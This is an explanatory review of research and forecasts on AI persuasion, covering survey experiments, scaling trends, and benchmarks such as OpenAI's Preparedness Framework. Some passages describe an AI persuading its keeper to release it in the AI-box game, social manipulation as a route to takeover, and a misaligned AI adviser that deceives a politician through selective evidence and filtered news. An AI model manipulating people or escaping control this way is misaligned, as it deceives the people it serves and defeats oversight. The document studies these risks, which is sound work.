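# Forecasts of superhuman AI persuasion and what measured scaling trends imply

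## How persuasion by AI is measured

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). Persuasion by AI here means text that a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes to change what somebody thinks or does. Most of the research concerns political opinions, and its results so far are puzzling. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of the day wrote messages barely more persuasive than those of models a tenth of their size. Two years later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,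 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. Both studies measure persuasion as an average shift in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion with a survey experiment that randomly assigns who is exposed to the persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. Participants first passed a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that the study might involve an AI model, and gave some personal details. Software then picked an issue at random for each participant, who rated their agreement with a stance on it using three items scored from 0 to 100 and wrote a few lines explaining the rating. The persuasion was either a message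 to read or a conversation with a model instructed to win the participant over to the stance. Participants answered the same three items again immediately afterwards.

Other participants form the control group. They answer the same questions but meet no persuasion. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the stance is "the government should build more nuclear power stations". The people who talk to the model start at an average of 40 and finish at 52. The control group also starts at 40 and finishes at 42, perhaps because answering a question twice makes some people reconsider. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two shifts:

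(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the model with 12.

Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups are similar on average before anyone sees a message. A rating beforehand is therefore not essential, but it makes the estimate more precise because the analysis can account for each person's initial view. In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their 25,982 American participants for a rating only once, after the message, and compared it with the ratings of people who had seen no message.

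Control groups also differ from study to study. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Researchers call this an active control, and it cancels out any effect that simply chatting with a machine has on people's answers. An effect measured this way is not quite the same quantity as one measured against a group that had no conversation, so small differences between studies deserve little weight.

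An effect of 10 points is an average change. Every participant might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Points also differ from the percentages in headlines. If one persuader moves people by 5 points and another by 10, the second is 100% more persuasive, but the difference is 5 points.

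### Static messages and dialogues

Researchers test AI persuasion in one of two formats. A static message is a single text, usually of about 200 words, that the participant reads and cannot answer. A dialogue is a text conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let dialogues run from two to ten exchanges and paid participants the same fee even if they left after two. On average, people stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

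The same team assigned some participants to read a 200-word message and others to have a conversation with the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion by 2.94 points more than the message did, a 41% larger effect. With the larger GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. By these figures, the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points with either model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the back-and-forth from the effect of the amount of text, because nine minutes of conversation probably contain much more argument than 200 words do.

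By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that chats persuaded people no better than one generic message. GPT-4 argued with some 3,700 Americans about immigration or school education, always against the participant's own view, through either a single message or a six-turn chat. Most versions shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and the researchers estimated that their design could reliably detect differences between formats only if they were about 1.5 to 2 points or more. A 41% advantage on top of a 3-point effect is only 1.2 points, so the study could have missed a dialogue bonus of that proportion, though its results give no positive sign of one. The larger British experiments are the better guide for conversations of about ten minutes, but whether dialogue has an advantage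 in a quick exchange remains open.

### What makes one model larger than another

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In the 2025 experiments, the open models, which anyone can download, had between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

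Training compute combines the two. It is the number of arithmetic operations that went into the training, in units called FLOP. The figures that Hackenburg and colleagues list for open models follow a rule of thumb of six operations for every parameter and every token. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

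Models can rank differently by compute than by parameter count. Qwen1.5-14B has nearly twice as many parameters as that Llama model, but it was trained on only 4 trillion tokens and used less than half the compute.

Training compute is easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The smallest model in the 2025 experiments was trained with 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the largest, xAI's Grok-3-beta, with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. The largest therefore used about 64,000 times as much compute, a difference of nearly five orders of magnitude. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, because the companies behind the largest models do not publish such details. Even if it is off by a factor of two, the difference changes by only about a third of an order of magnitude.

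Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Two models of the same size can behave quite differently after it, so if a large model persuades better than a small one, the cause may be its size or how carefully its developer post-trained it. To separate these effects, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical post-training on 100,000 example conversations, none chosen for persuasiveness. They could not do the same for OpenAI's and xAI's models, which the companies had already post-trained in undisclosed ways. A trend line through the open models is therefore a cleaner test of size, but it leaves out the models people actually use.

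### Why a straight line can mean diminishing returns

Once researchers have an effect for each model, they plot effect against size and ask what shape the points make. Writing *C* for training compute, a log-linear trend has the form

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*),

where *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. The table compares such a trend with a flat one and an exponential one. All its numbers are invented: each trend starts at 6 points, the log-linear one gains 2 points at every tenfold step, and the exponential one doubles.

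| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Flat: effect in points | Log-linear: effect in points | Log-linear: points gained per extra unit of compute | Exponential: effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | – | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 0.022 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 12 | 0.0022 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 14 | 0.00022 | 96 |

The log-linear column forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. This looks like steady progress, even though the first 2 points took 9 extra units of compute and the last 2 took 9,000. On an ordinary axis, the same numbers rise steeply at the left edge and then almost level off. Hackenburg and colleagues printed their 2024 curve both ways, side by side, and a reader who saw only one panel could misjudge how fast persuasion was improving.

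A log-linear trend has diminishing returns but no ceiling of its own. Each doubling of compute adds about 0.3 × *b*, which is 0.6 of a point in this example. If developers multiplied their compute by ten every few years, persuasion would rise by the same small amount in each period. Under the exponential trend, it would rise by more each period, but only for a while, because the scale stops at 100 points and one more doubling in the table would give 192. (Strictly, a quantity that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute follows a power law in compute; it is exponential in the number of tenfold increases.)

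Slopes from different studies need to be in the same units before they can be compared. In 2024 Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size as the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so one unit on their axis is a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying a slope per natural-log unit by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase in parameters. Even then, a tenfold increase in parameters usually means a more than tenfold increase in compute, because developers usually train larger models on more text.

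The equation also helps explain the opening puzzle. The slope *b* describes how models compare with one another, but whether they beat people depends on the height of the whole line, and so on *a*, which can shift with the format of the exchange or the instructions the model receives. Models could differ from each other by a point or two and still all be more persuasive than the best human persuader in the experiment.

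### What an average effect hides

Persuasive messages shift opinion much more on some issues than on others. In the 2024 experiment, a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points on average, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.3 points across issues. If the effects are normally distributed, about a third of issues would have effects below 3.5 points or above 8.1. Messages about privatising veterans' healthcare shifted opinion a lot, while those about affirmative action shifted it comparatively little. Effects varied even more between individual messages, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

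Studies also measure how far AI shifts people's preferences between candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The average British participant moved more than that on a policy issue in 2025, but the studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much.

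The measured effect also depends on participants' initial views. Across all the persuasive conditions in the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the stance. This is partly because someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points. A study can therefore report a larger effect with the same persuader if it recruits more people who disagree.

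The largest omission is how long the effect lasts, because the headline figures come from ratings that people give minutes after the conversation ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after one month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contests, for which Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The two results come from different models and different participants, so they do not make a proper decay curve, but together they suggest that more than half the effect disappears within weeks and that a small part can last for most of a year.

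Effects on other outcomes fade at different rates. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), American Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, and about 21% of the increase remained a week later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no decline in a study of 400 people. Participants who had a reflective conversation with AI became more willing to admit that they might be wrong than a control group did, and the difference was just as large after 14 days. However, the study measured a general attitude towards one's own beliefs rather than a stance on a policy, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could have shrunk by almost half.

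## The forecasts that superhuman persuasion would come early

In a one-sentence post on 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman forecast that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". He did not say when he expected this to happen, why he expected it, or what would count as superhuman. Other people had already published reasons that could have supported his forecast, some of them years earlier.

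He predicted that superhuman persuasion would come early, whereas the older claim was that a sufficiently intelligent machine could talk people into almost anything. A machine that surpasses people at everything will presumably surpass them at persuasion too, but persuasion could still be one of the last abilities to arrive. Some of the best-known writing about persuasive AI supports only the older claim.

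### Persuasion by a superintelligence

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an AI much smarter than a human would persuade its keeper to release it, even if it was sealed in a computer and could communicate only by text. He was replying to people who thought these restrictions would make a dangerous AI harmless. When some people said that no words could make them release it, he offered to play the AI in a game with them.

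The rules of this "AI-box experiment" strongly favor the gatekeeper. The two players talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may argue, refuse to argue or drop out of character, and wins by not releasing the AI. The AI player may invent anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer if the gatekeeper demands one, and the game treats it as real. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. Neither player may reveal the conversation without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after the first two games, played in March and July 2002, but said he had followed the AI player's rules during those games. He had promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he failed.

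Both let him out. He then played three more games, with stakes in the thousands of dollars, and won the first and lost the other two. Three wins in five is striking, since the gatekeepers only had to keep saying no. But Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy means that nobody else can examine how he won. The gatekeepers were a handful of people who had chosen to play, and letting out a pretend AI has few real consequences. At most, the games show that some people can be wrong about what could persuade them. Because the persuader was human, the games are not evidence of how much more persuasive a machine would be, or when it would become so.

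In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and win support. The other five superpowers were intelligence amplification, strategy, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI might have some of these skills and lack others, so persuasion could come first. However, Bostrom also described an AI that is very good at AI research and uses that skill to build the social skills it lacks, in which case superhuman persuasion would come after another superhuman ability.

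### Practice on millions of conversations

In his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect AI persuasion before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was writing when GPT-3 was new and chatbots were still poor conversation partners. He called persuasion "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that solving it does not require AGI. Campaigns already tested their advertisements on sample audiences, and recommendation algorithms already chose what people read. Kokotajlo saw no reason why these weak persuasion tools could not keep improving well before AGI.

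He also thought persuasion had a lot of room for improvement, because many ways of persuading someone work well only after a great deal of adjustment. A human persuader never gets enough attempts to find the version that works on a particular kind of person, whereas an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. In his invented example, the system has learned that a certain type of person usually gets flustered when challenged about machine consciousness. It makes the challenge, expresses sympathy, changes the subject and returns a week later with its main argument. Half of the flustered people then go along with the argument, compared with a tenth normally.

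A rough calculation shows how much practice this sort of learning takes. Suppose that one opening line persuades people 1 point better than another, and that individual shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a persuader needs to try each opening on about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300 people.

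Comparing the two openings therefore takes about 12,500 conversations. A canvasser who had 20 a day would need more than 600 working days to make this one comparison. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would have enough in about 18 minutes, provided it could tell which ones had worked. Kokotajlo expected language models to help identify those too, because they could easily infer someone's ideology from what they wrote.

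People learn to see through familiar propaganda, so propagandists need to find new approaches quickly. In the past, they had to rely on slow, noisy signs of whether a new approach was working. Kokotajlo thought that an AI learning constantly from the whole population might stay ahead of its audience. He thought even a tool that made a political idea spread 10% faster, or made a request 30% more likely to succeed, would be a big deal.

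His own forecast was much milder than the argument might suggest. He labelled the essay speculation, expected progress to be "gradual and slow", and thought defences would improve too. He thought society's ability to reason together would likely deteriorate somewhat, but not massively. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem was potentially more important than AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

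### Advantages that need no extra skill

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), which appeared seven months before Altman's post, gives several reasons why an AI could be more persuasive than a dedicated human. One resembles Kokotajlo's argument. An AI that encourages patients to exercise can learn from every patient it has dealt with, which is more than any doctor will ever meet. An AI can also write many replies and send only the one it predicts will be most persuasive. It does not get tired, lose patience or worry about its reputation. It can also play a role, such as a therapist, and people may then trust it as they would a person in that role.

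Several of these advantages increase the amount of persuasion rather than its quality. A doctor may see a patient once every few months, while an AI with the same arguments can send a message on the day the patient is most likely to listen. The AI could change more behaviour than the doctor without being more persuasive in any single conversation. That would matter, but it would not obviously fulfil Altman's forecast.

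Burtell and Woodside's best example of persuasive skill was Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and often betray one another. Cicero finished first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. It succeeded partly by predicting what the other players intended and fitting its messages to those intentions. However, a game with fixed rules and a clear winner is an unusually good setting for learning to do this, and the tournament result reflects Cicero's moves as well as its messages.

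Burtell and Woodside also listed reasons an AI might persuade less well. It has no body, so it cannot use posture or facial expression to win trust. It also lacks first-hand experience, and a restaurant review means less from something that has never tasted food. Many people distrust new technology, especially if it belongs to a company or government they already distrust. People also tend to adopt the views of those around them, and it was unclear whether they would conform to a machine in private.

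They warned that if AI systems became "more persuasive than 99% of humans" and spread without regulation, public discussion could deteriorate badly, and people's beliefs could come to depend on the few who ran the systems. A system at that level would be more persuasive than almost everyone a voter normally meets, but 1% of humanity would still be better. They did not estimate when AI would overtake humans.

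### Barnes's odds

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes estimated how likely it was that developers could build a highly persuasive AI system at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning. She assumed that somebody would spend about $100 million on persuasion, on top of ordinary progress in machine learning. By strategic planning she meant planning for months ahead across different fields, well enough to do, for example, 90% of a chief executive's job. She drew heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk.

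She gave separate odds for three systems, each of which would have to work on about half the people who used it.

| System | What it would have to achieve | Odds of being possible at least a year before strategic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People talk to a charismatic avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and show them fake evidence. For the next few days they trust it more than their other sources. | 15% |
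| Companion | After some months people have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
| Assistant | People turn to it for advice on questions where they cannot check the answer, and they let it filter their news. | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but all three are well below a half, whereas Altman wrote that he expected persuasion to come first. The forecasts are not directly comparable, because none of Barnes's systems has to beat the best human persuader. Her odds could also be low either because persuasion might be too hard or because strategic AI might follow within months of it.

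Barnes argued for a gap of several years because persuasion gives a model faster feedback. A model can learn it from conversations that last minutes or hours, and even waiting several days to learn whether the person's opinion changed is an easier training problem than learning to act in the world for months. The model can start by imitating skilled humans and get early hints of progress from the tone of a person's replies. Barnes also expected ordinary persuasion to depend mostly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy and shared identity, all of which language models imitate well. She listed reasons to think that these systems could be possible within five to ten years of 2021, or between 2026 and 2031.

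Against this, Barnes pointed out that existing persuasion seemed to achieve little. Political canvassing in the United States had small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda she found were mostly around one or two percentage points of vote share. The American government's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, although she doubted that it was well run. Kokotajlo thought the quality of public reasoning had probably declined in the age of the internet, which was consistent with persuasion tools getting steadily stronger. Barnes thought the effects of social media were probably exaggerated, and that past predictions of such declines had usually been wrong.

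One of her replies was that AI could have a large influence without superhuman skill. Human persuasion may achieve little because a canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter. She guessed that friends and partners, who get years, have much more influence. An AI companion of average persuasiveness would have that much time with each of millions of people.

Barnes came to doubt that the order mattered as much as her essay assumed. She thought that if strategic AI arrived soon after persuasive AI, the larger worry would be an AI that seeks power and uses manipulation as one of many tools. She also thought the worst effects of persuasion might come later still, if developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense but people still could not protect their thinking from persuasive systems. She judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the standard risk of misaligned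 AI.

### Accidental persuasion and trusted advisers

Altman returned to the subject on 17 October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen asked about users whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to encourage. Altman called this a real but very small problem and said he worried more about AI models taking over by accident. He thought people gave this possibility too little attention. Discussions of AI safety usually concern bad people misusing AI or an AI deliberately taking over. Altman said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something without intending to.

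Cowen was unmoved. As a professor, he said, "I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually." Altman answered that he hoped Cowen was right.

This worry differs from the 2023 prediction because it requires no exceptional skill. A slight push would be enough if it reached everybody and always went in the same direction. Burtell and Woodside had already defined AI persuasion so that it needed no intent. Their example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had never meant it to persuade him of. A slow shift across a whole population would be much harder to detect than an accident involving one engineer, because everyone would have talked to the model, leaving no control group.

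The 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a deliberate persuader, but one that relies on the same sort of everyday trust. The post argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its example, a politician has an AI adviser that has been right about almost everything. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and the chief of staff seem to agree, but both relied on the same AI. When the politician asks for the other side of the argument, the AI supplies that side's weakest points. It hardly needs to lie, because it can choose which evidence to show.

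The author answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly, to which the author replies that they are already adopting it quickly. In January 2026, the American defence secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist claims they have an incentive to disbelieve. The author replies that politicians have an incentive to believe the AI, since those who distrust a very capable adviser will act more slowly than rivals who trust theirs. The third is that someone could correct the AI's lie, but the politician may never see the correction because the AI also filters the news. A second AI might expose the first, but only if its goals led it to do so and somebody put it in a position to.

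The author thinks a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. It is debatable whether this is persuasion. Leaders already defer to human experts who overstate the importance of their own fields, and people don't usually credit those experts with unusual powers of persuasion. The AI in the story is influential because its advice on other matters is so good.

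That makes the post weak evidence for Altman's order of events. Its author has run tabletop exercises, role-playing games devised by the creators of *AI 2027*, in which players act out a period of rapid AI progress. Players have to decide how persuasive the AIs are, and the author thinks most set the level too low. But by that point in the game, the AIs already outperform humans at every job that people can do remotely and have made AI research 100 times faster. Extreme persuasion therefore arrives with general superiority or after it. Barnes's assistant earns trust in much the same way, by being right about things that its user can check, but it only has to be good at everyday questions. If that kind of trust is enough for extreme persuasion, it could still come early.

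### What would count against the case

The argument for early persuasion depends on four assumptions, and evidence could undermine each of them separately.

**Feedback is plentiful.** Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay people to talk to an AI for 5 million hours. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute chats, about 390 times the number of people who took part in the British experiments of 2025. The quality of the feedback is a bigger problem than the quantity. People can say what they think straight after a chat, but in the 2026 contests most of the effect had disappeared when researchers asked again months later. A model that learns from immediate ratings could become very good at producing changes of mind that do not last. Follow-up surveys would fix this, but the model would learn much more slowly.

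An AI cannot easily replace human feedback with practice against itself, as Go programs have done. Burtell and Woodside describe an earlier Diplomacy agent that learned entirely through self-play in a version of the game without messages. It outperformed humans in two-player games but did extremely badly against opponents that had learned from human games. The assumption would be much less plausible if further training on human conversations stopped improving results with new participants, or improved only the answers people give in the first few minutes.

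**Persuasion needs no physical action.** An AI can persuade someone entirely through a text conversation, whereas an AI that designs a new drug still needs a laboratory. Persuasion therefore looks like an ability that software could master on its own. The contests in which AI beat professional canvassers fit this assumption but do not test it, because the canvassers were typing and could not use their faces, their voices or any advantage of meeting people in person. A fairer test would compare AI in text with skilled people in person, with equal time on the same issues. If the people won easily, persuasion would depend on physical presence more than the forecasts allow.

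**Barnes considered whether human minds have weaknesses that a persuader could exploit.** She gave an evolutionary reason for doubt: our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change what we do. This argument doesn't apply to mathematics, where our ancestors had nothing to defend against. But some brain injuries and illnesses make people certain of plainly false things, such as that impostors have replaced their families, so strong conviction without evidence is possible. Barnes thought it much harder to produce a chosen belief than one of these natural delusions, but she wondered whether a person's sense of whom to trust might be easier to manipulate, as it seems to be in cults.

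Even Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to find a sequence of words that would reliably control a person. He thought such attacks were more likely to work on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try inputs until one succeeds, while nobody can reset a person and start the conversation again. AI can still look for arguments that work on many similar people, which requires only that people's weaknesses follow patterns. If very different persuaders, with very different amounts of training, all levelled off at about the same effect, that would suggest that there is a limit to how much people can be persuaded and that AI is already near it.

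**General intelligence is not required.** The 2024 finding that large models wrote barely more persuasive messages than much smaller ones suggests that a model can be persuasive without being especially clever. But it also makes ordinary progress in AI less likely to produce superhuman persuasion, so the forecasts have to rely more on special training, long relationships or trust. The assumption would fail if the most persuasive systems always turned out to be the most generally capable ones, even after developers had trained smaller models specifically to persuade. Altman's prediction would fail more directly if AI surpassed the best humans at most other intellectual work but not at persuasion.

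The forecasts differ a great deal in how far anyone could check them:

| Author | Date | Claim | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | An AI far smarter than humans could take over a human mind through text alone | Not before such an AI exists. Games between humans test a weaker claim. |
| Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises him | 2014 | Social manipulation is one of six abilities that could help an AI take control, and skill at AI research might produce it | Partly. It has no date and no required level of skill. |
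| Kokotajlo | 2020 | Persuasion tools may become powerful before AGI, probably through gradual improvement | Partly. Experiments can track improvement, but he set no threshold. |
| Barnes | 2021 | 15% to 30% odds, depending on the system, that strong persuasion is possible at least a year before strategic AI | Mostly. The systems have definitions, but if nobody spends the $100 million, nobody will know what it could have bought. |
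| Burtell and Woodside | March 2023 | AI more persuasive than 99% of humans could seriously damage public discussion | The 99% level, yes. The damage would be hard to trace to one cause. |
| Altman, in the post that the University of Birmingham reproduces | 25 October 2023 | Superhuman persuasion will come well before superhuman general intelligence | Yes, once people agree on both thresholds and on what "well before" means. |
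| Altman, on Conversations with Tyler | 17 October 2025 | A model that everyone talks to might change the world's beliefs by accident | Hardly, if everyone uses it. Trials could detect small shifts earlier. |
| *Powerful misaligned AIs* | 2026 | A powerful AI adviser could get most people to do something slightly crazy | Partly. Researchers could plant false advice among good advice, but only with the AIs that exist now. |

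## What would count as superhuman persuasion

Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 462* (2026), used the heading "Superpersuasion" for the contests in which AI beat debaters and canvassers. Four months later, Elon Musk predicted that many people, perhaps including himself, would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". Gamers use "one-shotted" to mean defeated with a single attack (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI*, 2026). Superhuman persuasion already exists in Clark's sense, but nobody has seen the kind Musk described. Judging whether Altman's forecast has come true requires first choosing between meanings like these.

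Altman's own company published one set of definitions less than two months after his post. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the persuasive ability of models at four levels:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or as a conversation with a random person.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a phrase that OpenAI did not define.
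- Critical: able to persuade "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest".

OpenAI described only the Critical level as superhuman. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* treated Altman's post as a preview of the framework. If he meant the Critical level, he was predicting something far beyond winning a debate. Under OpenAI's rules, it could release a model only if safeguards kept the risk at Medium or below, and could continue developing one only if the risk was High or below.

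### Ordinary people and high percentiles

The easiest test for an AI to pass is persuading people better than an average person does. For a fair comparison, both have to argue for the same stance, with similar people and for the same length of time. The human also needs a reason to try, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues offered their ordinary persuaders a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth. Preparation is harder to equalise, since a language model has been trained on far more text about almost any policy than a recruited participant has read. Even a fair win would not count as "superhuman" in most fields, including chess, where programs could beat the average person in the 1970s.

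A high percentile is a more demanding standard. Burtell and Woodside warned about AI more persuasive than 99% of humans, and OpenAI built a test that gives its results as percentiles. The test, described in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025), uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI collects old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then has a model write its own replies. Human evaluators read each post with a reply and rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

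The resulting "percentile" is the chance that a random reply from the model gets a higher rating than a random human reply. This is not the same as the model's rank among human writers. Suppose both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and the model's average is *d* standard deviations above the human average. Then

chance of winning = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A 78% chance of winning means that *d* is about 1.09, so the model's average reply beats about 86% of human replies. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results far above the 95th percentile. At exactly 95%, *d* is 2.33 and the average reply already beats 99% of human ones.

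*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a post for the research organisation Forethought, reports that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile, citing an earlier OpenAI document. OpenAI's o3-mini system card puts GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI concluded that none of the three was clearly superhuman and rated o3-mini Medium risk for persuasion.

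The human replies came from people who choose to spend their time arguing on a persuasion forum, so they set a higher standard than the average person would. But the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds. On the forum, the person who wrote the post awards a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Linch reports that when researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies there, the accounts they used reached the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts also used false identities, in one case that of a rape victim. The difference between 78 and 98 could come from the false identities, the live setting or the different measure of success.

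A true ranking of people would have another weakness, because human persuaders seem to differ very little in short text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation between persuaders in the same group was about 0.7 points. If so, an AI would beat 99% of a group by moving opinion 1.6 points more than the group's average, and its audience would end up with nearly the same opinions as an average persuader's audience.

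### The best available experts

A contest with experts avoids some of this, because the AI has to beat particular people who are known to be good. But the "best available" experts are only the best who will sign up. Hackenburg and colleagues paid debaters £30 an hour and canvassers £140, plus prizes of up to £1,000, though they note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

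The researchers gave the expert debaters several advantages. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. However, the software prevented everyone from pasting text, and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept them from getting AI help, but also from sending answers prepared in advance, as a professional might in ordinary work.

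Whether the AI counts as superhuman depends most on how the comparison treats message length and writing speed. The AI beat coached debaters, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human writing speed. In chess, people and programs get the same time on the clock, and the program can consider as many moves as that time allows. By that standard, speed is part of the AI's skill and the AI won. That result matters to a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff. Someone who expects or fears that AI will find powerful arguments no human would think of should give more weight to the comparison with equal numbers of words, in which the AI only tied.

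The two sides also need equal knowledge of the person they are persuading. In these contests the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, whereas a doctor may have known a patient for years and a chatbot may have months of that patient's messages. A test could give both persuaders the same information about the person, or let each use what it would normally know. The second is more realistic, but it measures access to information as well as skill.

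Whether the AI must be honest is harder to settle because people disagree about whether lying counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 framework put deception and social engineering (tricking people into revealing secrets or granting access) in its persuasion category, and Linch also includes deception. If an AI beats a human by inventing evidence, it has won a persuasion contest under OpenAI's and Linch's definitions but not under Simon's. Even under the first two, the result is unfair if the human had to tell the truth.

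Some tests cannot show whether a model is more persuasive than human experts. In one OpenAI test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays the victim, so no human is being persuaded. A version of o3-mini without safeguards got a payment in 79% of games, but only 9% of the available money. In another test, people choose which of two models' political messages they find more persuasive, but the models aren't compared with a human persuader.

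### The best humans in every medium

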